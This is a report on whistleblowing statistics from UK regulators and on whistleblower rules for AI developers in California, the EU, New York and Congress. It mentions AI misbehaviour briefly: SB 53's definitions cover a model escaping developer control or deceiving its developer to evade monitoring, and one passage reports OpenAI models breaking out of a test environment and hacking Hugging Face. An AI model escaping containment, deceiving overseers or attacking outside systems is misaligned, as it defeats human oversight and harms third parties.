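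A whistleblower's report can lead to action without a penalty. In one of the Bank of England's anonymised cases, a whistleblower alleged that a firm had artificially inflated its profits from new business, and that senior managers were complicit and pressed staff to go along. Supervisors raised this in confidence with the firm and its external auditors, which the Bank says reduced the risk of misstated accounts.

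### Three rates from 36 reports

Figures from the Regulator of Social Housing, which is outside the four industries, show how ambiguous "further action" is. According to its *Whistleblowing report 2024-25* (2025), it received 36 qualifying disclosures, referred 33 for more detailed consideration and investigated 21. None led or contributed to regulatory action. The share acted on could fairly be 92%, 58% or zero, depending on whether action means referral, investigation or regulatory action (the first two percentages are calculated from the report's figures).

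A similar division gives 37% for HMRC in 2024/25, but the two sets of figures do not show which body takes its whistleblowers more seriously.

The choice of denominator also affects the rate of action in very small programmes. The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), which checks whether public authorities comply with environmental law, received ten whistleblowing reports in 2025/26, of which four qualified. Three of the others had nothing to do with environmental law, and three came from people who did not work for the authority concerned. If the OEP acted on two of the four, its rate would be 50% of qualifying reports or 20% of all reports. Protect's *Regulator whistleblowing reports shows huge variation in case number and action taken* described differences of this kind in regulators' reports for 2020/21, and more recent reports still do not use a common method.

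### One FCA caseload, two rates

The FCA grades its outcomes, and for one year it published them in two ways. It had previously counted only action on reports received during the year, which follows the wording of the 2017 rule. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) added a column for all cases closed during the year, regardless of when the report arrived. The last two rows of the table are calculations, except for the 52%.

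| Outcome in 2023/24 | Reports received that year | All cases closed that year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significant action | 2 | 61 |
| Lesser action | 55 | 486 |
| Informed the FCA's work, no direct action | 127 | 409 |
| Recorded for reference, or other | 40 | 87 |
| Direct action as a share of closed cases | 25% | 52% |
| Direct action as a share of the 1,124 received | 5% | – |

The same casework thus produced a rate of either 5% or 52%. Most of the gap comes from reports that were still open. The FCA had closed only 224 of the year's 1,124 reports by the end of March, so the other 900 had no outcome to count.

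But even among closed cases, only 25% of the year's own reports led to direct action, so unfinished work doesn't explain the low rate. The rate for older reports, found by subtracting one column from the other, was 60% (490 of 819). The likely reason is that staff can close a vague or misdirected report within weeks, while a serious one takes longer, as the FCA says of cases that lead to stronger action. A rate based on the cases a regulator finishes first will therefore be too low, even if it excludes open cases.

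The higher figure is also easy to misread. According to the official description of the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2024/25* (2025), the FCA acts on over 50% of the disclosures it receives, and it had reviewed and closed 46% of that year's reports. It can't have acted on more than half of the year's reports unless it acted on many that it had not yet closed. The over 50% figure makes sense as a share of closed cases, which included a large backlog.

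Reports to the FCA grew slowly from 1,046 in 2020/21 to 1,131 in 2024/25, then jumped 22% in 2025/26. The FCA regulates nearly 35,000 businesses, so it now receives about one report a year for every 25 of them (a calculation). The PRA and the Bank receive about one for every five PRA firms, as one would expect, since those firms include the country's largest banks. The FCA expects more reports when it takes over the supervision of lawyers and accountants for money laundering. In 2025/26 it already closed 123 fewer cases than it received, after reducing its backlog by 632 the year before (calculations).

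### More serious outcomes in 2026

The FCA's quarterly figures show a sudden change in the severity of its action. The table draws on the FCA's *Whistleblowing quarterly data* editions from 2025 Q2 onwards, including 2026 Q2 (2026). The outcomes in the last row come from Chmiel's *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* (2026). Several figures in the last column are calculations.

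| Quarter | Received | Closed | Significant action | Any direct action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| April–June 2025 | 315 | 350 | 8 (2%) | 155 (44%) |
| July–September 2025 | 405 | 356 | 19 (5%) | 160 (45%) |
| October–December 2025 | 281 | 282 | 9 (3%) | 105 (37%) |
| January–March 2026 | 355 | 265 | 23 (9%) | 103 (39%) |
| April–June 2026 | 333 | 395 | 56 (14%) | 170 (43%) |

The FCA took significant action, such as restricting what a firm may do, in almost as many cases in April to June 2026 as in the whole of the previous reporting year. Significant action had replaced lesser steps, such as letters and visits, and the share of closed cases with any direct action was slightly lower than before. As Chmiel points out, the rise in significant action does not mean that the FCA acted on seven times as many reports as a year earlier.

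The FCA may have become tougher, the reports may have become more serious, or many of the 56 reports may have concerned the same few firms. The FCA counts reports, so if ten employees complain about one broker and the FCA restricts that broker's permissions, ten significant actions can appear in the table. The FCA also introduced a new case-management system in 2025/26, and staff may now record outcomes differently. Confidentiality rules prevent the FCA from naming firms, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and one quarter of data is too little to establish a new rate.

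Commentators pick a grade to suit their point, as coverage of the last quarter of 2025 shows. MLex's *UK's FCA had 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 last year* (2026) reported action in 105 cases, 37% of those closed. In MoneyAge's *FCA receives 281 whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*, Priya Dave, a lawyer who used to work at the FCA, cited the 3% that led to significant action and said the fall in reports was no surprise.

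Both figures are correct, but Dave's explanation for the fall is weak. People who decided between October and December whether to write to the FCA could not have known that quarter's results, which came out in February. The share for April to June 2025 was even lower, yet the next quarter brought the most reports of the five quarters. A low rate of serious action may still discourage people, but these quarterly changes are not evidence that it does.

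An action can also matter far more than its grade suggests. In one case from 2023/24, a whistleblower told the FCA that a firm was doing business with unregulated firms. FCA staff visited, and the firm agreed to stop all its business. A visit on its own belongs in the lower grade. Another firm corrected misleading promotions on its website after a letter from the FCA, which would go in the same grade, though the consequences for that firm were much smaller.

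### A nuclear caseload that tripled

The ONR received 11 new protected disclosures in 2024/25 and 35 in 2025/26. It gives no reason for the increase. It separately counts "concerns", which can come from the public as well as employees. These also rose, from 38 to 55. If staff had simply started to classify more concerns as protected disclosures, the number of concerns should have fallen.

| ONR protected disclosures | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
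|---|---:|---:|
| Open at the start of the year | 4 | 10 |
| New | 11 | 35 |
| Closed | 5 | 19 |
| No regulatory action | 3 | 13 |
| Routine oversight | 1 | 3 |
| Enforcement, or investigation and prosecution | 1 | 3 |
| Open at the end of the year | 10 | 26 |

Over the two years, four of the 24 closed cases (17%) led to enforcement or prosecution. Including the cases that inspectors will follow up in their ordinary work raises the share to 33% (both percentages are this report's calculations). With so few cases, if two had been decided differently, either figure would have moved by eight percentage points.

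The enforcement in 2024/25 was a letter, according to the ONR. A disclosure closed the next year led to a prosecution, a much stronger result than most of the FCA's direct actions. The ONR's 17% also can't be compared with the NRC's average of about 22% of reactor concerns substantiated, because a British worker may be right about a fault that the site has already repaired. The ONR might then take no action, while the NRC would still count such a concern as substantiated.

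The backlog is more worrying. The ONR closed nearly four times as many disclosures in 2025/26 as the year before, yet ended the year with more than twice as many open. An internal audit found that its whistleblowing process was fit for purpose overall but needed better governance and resourcing. If reports keep arriving at the new rate, each will probably start taking longer to handle before the outcomes change.

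### Medicines and aviation

In 2021 the MHRA heard from 101 whistleblowers and 33 other people. In the first half of 2022 it heard from 27 whistleblowers, about half the 2021 rate, and 13 other people. The figures do not include outcomes.

Manufacturing was the largest subject of the reports in 2021, with 37 referrals, followed by criminal enforcement (29), medical devices (20), the distribution of medicines (19) and clinical trials (10). One report can go to several teams, so the referrals do not add up to the number of people who reported.

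The MHRA's reports are most often about how medicines are made, but none of the American drug-company fraud settlements that Kesselheim and colleagues studied was about this. Factory workers in Britain evidently do notice problems and report them. The American suits probably miss such problems because a dirty production line is hard to turn into a claim for lost public money. A country that judged drug-industry whistleblowing by its fraud suits would therefore overlook these reports.

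Only 8% of the people who contacted the MHRA were anonymous, though the MHRA notes that some people use pseudonyms, so the true share was somewhat higher. At the FCA, about 32% of whistleblowers left no contact details in 2025/26.

The CAA asks people to raise a concern with their own organisation before reporting it, although it will assess a report from someone who hasn't. Its telephone line takes only voicemail, and staff can't return calls. If it decides not to investigate, it gives no more updates. None of this is unlawful or unusual, but each practice probably discourages some people from reporting, and they may be the people whose employers are least willing to listen.

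The nearest comparable aviation count comes from the Irish Aviation Authority, whose *Protected Disclosures Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 15 external reports for the year, including one that another regulator had passed on. Ireland has its own whistleblowing law and a much smaller population, though it is home to a very large airline, so its figure cannot be used to estimate the British one. The Irish count does suggest that a national aviation regulator that offers no rewards can expect dozens of reports a year, rather than thousands, if it counts only protected disclosures from workers.

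### Retaliation claims in employment tribunals

The yearly reports are almost useless for measuring retaliation, because prescribed persons don't decide retaliation claims. Britain has no equivalent of OSHA to investigate them. A worker who believes her employer punished her for a report has to bring her own case to an employment tribunal. When asked how many of its whistleblowers had done so, the MHRA replied that it held no figures and was not required to record them.

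The worker must have reasonably believed that she was acting in the public interest and that her information tended to show a crime, a danger to health and safety, environmental damage or one of a few other kinds of wrongdoing. The FCA says the law does not normally protect personal grievances. If the employer dismissed her, the tribunal must also find that the report was the main reason, which is a harder test than the American one, where it is enough that the report contributed. For lesser punishments, such as a lost bonus, the report need only have materially influenced the employer.

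In the 2010s, tribunals upheld only a few per cent of whistleblowing claims at a hearing, while far more were settled or withdrawn. This figure is approximate and deserves less weight than the American tables, but the pattern is much like OSHA's.

The British figures also have limits. A dismissed worker often brings several claims at once, and may lose on whistleblowing but win on ordinary unfair dismissal. The statistics then record a failed whistleblowing claim, even though the worker received compensation. A change of computer system in 2021 interrupted the detailed figures on outcomes. A more fundamental limit is that no published series links reports made to a regulator with later tribunal claims, so nobody can calculate what share of the FCA's whistleblowers suffered retaliation for reporting to it.

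### The argument about rewards

After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards asked the regulators to examine the American practice of paying whistleblowers. The FCA and the PRA replied in July 2014 with a note, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, which advised against the practice. They had seen no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. In their view, rewards helped only the few people whose information led to a fine, and required an expensive system to administer. They also feared that rewards would encourage malicious reports, make courts distrust witnesses who stood to gain, and lead employees to bypass their company's own reporting channels.

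Some of these objections have held up better than others. Evidence was lacking in early 2014 partly because the SEC had only had time to make a handful of awards. Work by Dey and colleagues on fraud suits has since given a fairly direct answer to the fear that whistleblowers would bypass internal channels, though it uses data from lawsuits rather than tips. The regulators were right about the cost of administration, since the SEC has to sort 27,000 tips a year, and right that most useful whistleblowers would never be paid.

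In December 2024 the Royal United Services Institute, a London security think tank, published *The Inside Track*, which examined reward programmes in the United States and Canada and made the case for using them in Britain against economic crime. The head of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes the largest frauds, had already called for paying whistleblowers. The strongest argument for payment is that serious financial crime is hard to detect from outside, and insiders who risk a well-paid career by reporting it get little from a tribunal system in which so few claims succeed.

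The government has accepted the argument in limited areas. The Competition and Markets Authority can pay up to £250,000 for information about cartels. In November 2025 HMRC opened a scheme that can pay 15% to 30% of the tax it collects as a result of a tip, if that tax is at least £1.5 million. At that threshold, the payment works out at £225,000 to £450,000. The FCA and the PRA have no such scheme.

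A percentage reward suits tax cases because the state collects money when the informant is right. A warning about a reactor or a batch of medicine may prevent great harm without bringing in any money, so the ONR and the MHRA would need a different formula, perhaps a fixed payment. They would also have to decide how much preventing an accident is worth.

HMRC's reward scheme could eventually provide the evidence that the regulators wanted in 2014. HMRC's count for 2024/25 covers people who reported their own employers before the new rewards existed, and the 2017 rule requires HMRC to keep publishing the same figure. A clear rise would suggest that rewards encourage workers to report. Whether their information was useful would take several more years to learn, because HMRC must first collect the tax.

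## Whistleblower rules for AI developers, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists reported on its exit agreements that May, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

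In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had sent the SEC a separate complaint about the company's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. If so, the agreements probably broke the rule that the SEC had already enforced against KBR and D. E. Shaw. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action.

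A dispute about AI safety went to the SEC, although it regulates securities, because it had a clear rule about silencing agreements and no federal agency had a programme for reports about dangerous AI models.

### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from acts that were not yet illegal. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public.

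In 2024, no American statute required AI developers to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, or to act on the result. A researcher who found that a new model gave usable help with this, and whose managers decided to release it anyway, would have had no broken rule to point to, unlike a reactor technician who sees a false signature.

Under the letter's proposals, companies would promise not to enforce agreements that barred criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The fourth promise was not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. This promise is the hardest to accept, because details of a dangerous capability may help people who want to misuse it.

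The argument about legality is sound, but it doesn't apply everywhere. British law protects reports about dangers to health and safety, and so do the general whistleblower laws of some American states. Legislators also have a practical reason to favour illegality as a test. Competent researchers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a judge deciding whether a worker's fear was reasonable needs a standard to apply. California addressed this by protecting warnings about lawful dangers but defining those dangers narrowly.

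### Who and what California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

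The whistleblower terms in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), protect a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

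A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no violation. In both cases, the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief but does not have to be right.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

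- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities and from information already publicly available in much the same form.

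These limits exclude many harms. For example, a chatbot that encouraged one vulnerable user after another to self-harm might hurt thousands of people, but not in a single incident. An employee who warned about it would have to show that the company had also broken SB 53, or rely on another law.

The definition of a covered employee matters just as much. Suppose three people at a large developer learn that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent: an employee who tests models for this danger, an employee who maintains servers, and an independent contractor who also tests for it. The first can report the danger under SB 53. The second probably can't, because managing such risks is not her job, and the contractor isn't covered because he is not an employee.

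The engineer's position improves if the company has broken its own published safety plan. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Breaking a safety promise can therefore violate the law, and California's general whistleblower statute protects ordinary employees who report violations. This protection may be more useful than the special protection for covered employees because it reaches many more people, although its usefulness depends on how much a company chose to promise.

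Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" is too strong a word for safety staff, who gained new rights, but it is fair for contractors.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees about their rights. Developers must either post a notice in the workplace or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure the employee acknowledges it.

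### Where a Californian report can go

SB 53 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a manager with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. Employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or California's Office of Emergency Services, although that office takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. An employee who reported to a state office other than the Attorney General's might have to rely on a different law for protection.

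Developers may not adopt any contract or policy that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. This rule covers the agreements described in the complaint to the SEC, but does not fully cover Kokotajlo's. SB 53 could still allow a promise never to criticise a company in public, if the promise made an exception for reports to managers and the authorities.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. For this channel, the employee only has to believe in good faith that her information shows a danger or violation. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. Officers and directors must receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except any director or officer whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. (National Law Review's summary extends the duty to all frontier developers, but the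 statute limits it to large ones.)

A monthly update is more than the British aviation regulator promises when it decides not to investigate. The company has to send the updates to someone whose name it doesn't know, which is a little awkward, but an anonymous mailbox or web form can solve that if employees trust it.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, and each side must prove the same things as under Sarbanes-Oxley and the aviation and nuclear laws. Unlike those laws, California's lets a judge quickly order a temporary halt to the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

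An employee who wins her case may recover her lawyers' fees, but there is no reward. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from large developers for failures such as missing documents and false statements, but not for retaliation.

### California's first yearly summary

The Attorney General must produce an annual report about covered employees' disclosures "beginning January 1, 2027". No count exists yet for the law's first year.

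The statute requires "anonymized and aggregated information" about reports the Attorney General has reviewed since the last summary. It does not require the number of reports received, the number that led to action or the number of employees who suffered retaliation. The Attorney General could include these figures anyway, but a single total of reviewed reports might be enough to comply, which is less than British regulators have to publish.

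Even a total of the reports reviewed would leave out many warnings. The server engineer's report about a broken safety plan might not count, because she isn't a covered employee. Reports made to federal agencies or through the company's own channel would not count unless someone also sent them to the Attorney General.

Confidentiality is also harder to protect when there are very few reports. If the office reviewed four reports in 2026 and three came from one company, a breakdown by subject might reveal who wrote them. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety. Journalists can't get the omitted details through a public records request, because the law exempts covered employees' reports from disclosure.

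The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing its own yearly summary of critical safety incidents on the same date. Most of the incident reports it summarises will come from the companies, which must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Adding the two summaries together would count these company reports as whistleblowing, the same mistake as counting the NRC's reports from companies that way.

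How staff sort what they receive will affect both series. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, predicts that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape California's approach for years.

### The European reporting tool

The European Union opened its reporting channel before extending legal protection to the people who would use it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, launched an online tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. The tool lets people anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

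The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). These people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Californian contractor with no protection under SB 53 could therefore use the tool if her company offers its model in Europe, though EU protection might do little for someone working in San Francisco.

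From 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act (Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025)). For the eight months before that, anonymity was the main safeguard for someone whose report concerned only the AI Act.

The directive, which the EU adopted in 2019, is generous by American standards. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. If she reports and then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove it had another reason. In some circumstances she can go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. This right to go public is fairly close to the fourth promise in the 2024 letter.

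Her report still has to concern the AI Act, but the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach.

The EU offers less than California on statistics. Under the directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly figures on reports, investigations and outcomes if they hold them centrally. This covers national authorities, but the AI Office appears to have no matching duty. The office also does not seem to have released any count in the tool's first year.

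If the office releases figures, they will need to separate whistleblower reports from complaints. The office also runs a complaints form, which requires people to give their names and contact details (European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*). A combined total of "reports under the AI Act" could consist mostly of complaints from the public.

### A federal bill still waiting

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would come closer to what the 2024 letter asked for. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees of AI companies and the companies' independent contractors. They could report security flaws that might let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's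 failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if that failure wasn't illegal.

The bill as introduced would send retaliation complaints to the Labor Department and let complainants go to federal court if the department took too long. This is the only proposal likely to produce public figures on retaliation, because OSHA's tables cover each whistleblower law separately. Those tables have recently been years behind, and the planned move of OSHA's whistleblower work to another office could interrupt them further.

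In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, and there is no sign that Congress has passed it since. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A different federal plan could end the Californian figures early. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described a package from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Obernolte hoped for a vote in December. The package would leave state laws of general application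 in place, so ordinary whistleblower statutes would probably survive, but SB 53's special protections and the yearly summary might be lost.

### New York and Illinois

On 17 September 2026 Letitia James, New York's Attorney General, urged people who knew of dangerous or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it to her office (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can report anonymously through the office's secure whistleblower portal, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

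She did this before the RAISE Act, the state's own law for frontier developers, had taken effect. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* explains that her office can already use a data security law, a federal law against hacking and its general powers. In November she announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which begins on 1 January 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)).

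The RAISE bill originally included employee protections (Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*). Legislators seem to have dropped them, since descriptions of the final law focus on safety disclosures and incident reports.

AI workers in New York may be better protected without AI-specific whistleblower rules. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to every industry, covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. It protects someone who reports an activity that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it has no threshold of 50 victims. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent.

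Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. If the Illinois law includes special protection for AI workers, it has attracted little notice. The state's general Whistleblower Act, with amendments effective January 2025, protects employees in all industries who warn a public body about a substantial and specific danger to health or safety.

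### Which figures will become public

The table below shows the position in December 2026. "None" means that there appears to be no duty to publish the figure.

| Rule | Status | Reports received | Reports acted on | Retaliation complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered employees' reports that the Attorney General reviewed; first summary due from 1 January 2027 | None | None |
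| EU reporting tool | Open since November 2025; legal protection due from 2 August 2026 | None | None | None |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | None | None | Probably, in Labor Department tables, if it passes |
| New York, portal and RAISE Act | Portal open; Act in force from 1 January 2027 | None | None | None |
| Illinois | Enacted | None known | None known | None known |

Officials can publish more than the law requires. James's office publicly asked for reports and may want to show that it received some. But officials tend to volunteer figures when the figures are favourable, so a single number in a press release would be weaker evidence than a yearly series with fixed definitions.

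### Developers' own policies

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy later in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. Under the policy, employees can raise concerns internally in several ways, including through an anonymous line, and remain free to go to government agencies. The policy also forbids retaliation. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

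Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for managing dangerous capabilities, staff could anonymously report breaches of the plan to the official in charge of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also promised a way to take such reports to the board, and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The last commitment goes further than SB 53, which does not protect public criticism, but a company can change its own policy more easily than legislators can change a law.

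SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal channel for reporting concerns, but not to publish its rules. No developer appears to publish how many concerns its staff raise. Boeing has at least disclosed how much its internal reports rose after the door-plug accident. Without even a figure like that, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's employees trust the internal channel or have never used it.

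### Disputed dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Two dismissals show how hard it is for outsiders to establish retaliation. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Devin Kim, one of the first people hired at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. Kim says he repeatedly warned that the company's neglect of safety, especially for its chatbot Grok, would lead to unlawful acts ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He says that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, rejected the safety measures he proposed and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief company leaders on AI safety.

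Kim alleges in his lawsuit that his dismissal was connected to his warnings. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no ruling on his claims has been reported. He has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with AI risks. This gives him an interest in the subject but doesn't make his account less likely to be true.

SB 53 took effect after Kim lost his job, so his suit can't test the law's protections. It may be the first retaliation suit of its kind against a frontier developer, although similar disputes could have been settled privately before anyone filed. The suit is the clearest public allegation of retaliation so far, but it is unlikely to appear in California's summary, which will count disclosures to the Attorney General.

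In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legislation, acknowledge that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

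In many cases, suspicious timing is enough to start an OSHA investigation but not to decide it. An investigator would want to know when the discrimination complaint arrived, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI had treated other people accused of the same thing, none of which is public. SB 53 was in force by then, but concerns about a product's effect on children probably would not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk, and so would be covered only if the launch also broke one of the law's other rules.

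In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). He apparently didn't need a whistleblower, since the attack was already public and OpenAI itself had called it a "warning shot". Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, an allegation he has yet to prove. Employees who worked on those tests would be obvious witnesses, and some may also be covered employees who could have gone to his office before July. The summary due from January may show whether his office reviewed any reports in 2026, but it won't necessarily show when they arrived or what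 they concerned.

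## An estimate for the first years of an AI programme

California's first summary of reports from AI workers may contain only a single number, and the older programmes give a rough idea of how large it should be. The basic formula is:

expected reports per year = eligible workers × yearly reports per 1,000 workers ÷ 1,000

The expected number of confirmed reports is this result multiplied by the share of reports that a regulator confirms. All the forecasts below are calculations, only as reliable as the assumptions stated with them.

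### Eligible workers

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing for a planned share sale, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify, described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. Together, the two companies therefore employ between 9,800 and 13,300 people, and 12,000 is a reasonable middle figure.

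Google, Meta and xAI also train very capable models, but most people at Google and Meta do other work, and there seems to be no public count of those who work on these models. A guess of 8,000 people at all the other developers brings the total to 20,000.

The narrow group, the safety staff whom SB 53 calls covered employees, is even harder to count, as no developer appears to publish how many it has. The forecast assumes that they make up 5% of workers, or 1,000 people. The results for this group would fall by more than half if the true share were 2%, and double if it were 10%.

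Strictly, the formula should use the average workforce over the year. A company that doubles in size at a steady pace during the year has an average workforce of three-quarters of its year-end total, so using year-end headcounts makes the forecast somewhat too high.

### Reports per 1,000 workers

The low rate of 3 reports per 1,000 workers comes from nuclear power, where the median site had three onsite allegations in 2024. If a typical site employs very roughly 800 to 1,000 people, that is 3 to 3.75 reports per 1,000 workers. The rate for the whole industry is only about 1.6 per 1,000.

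Even 1.6 per 1,000 is high compared with aviation in a quiet year. In 2023 the FAA received 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing, which had roughly 170,000 employees, a rate of less than 0.1 per 1,000. For decades, nuclear workers have had a regulator that asks for their concerns, and NRC inspectors are based at their plants. AI workers have neither, so "low" here means low only compared with internal channels.

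For internal channels, the high rate comes from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its figures come from 4,052 organisations that use them. The median organisation received 16.5 reports per 1,000 employees in 2025, and the middle half ranged from 7.1 to 43.6. Organisations that also logged concerns raised in person or by email had a median of 23.6, compared with 10.6 for those that logged only web forms and hotline calls, so a company's reports can appear to double just because it records more of them.

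NAVEX also raises the median by leaving out organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees, for example, is included only if it received at least 20 reports per 1,000 employees. This probably explains much of the gap between organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, whose median was about 33 per 1,000, and larger ones, whose medians have stayed between roughly 9 and 14 since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic belong with the larger organisations, so 10 per 1,000 may be a better estimate for them than 16.5.

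Most internal reports would also have little to do with dangerous models. Workplace conduct, including harassment, discrimination and pay, made up 47.8% of the reports in NAVEX's data. If one report in ten at an AI developer concerned a serious danger, the rate of such reports would be 1.65 per 1,000, almost the same as the nuclear industry's overall rate of reports to its regulator.

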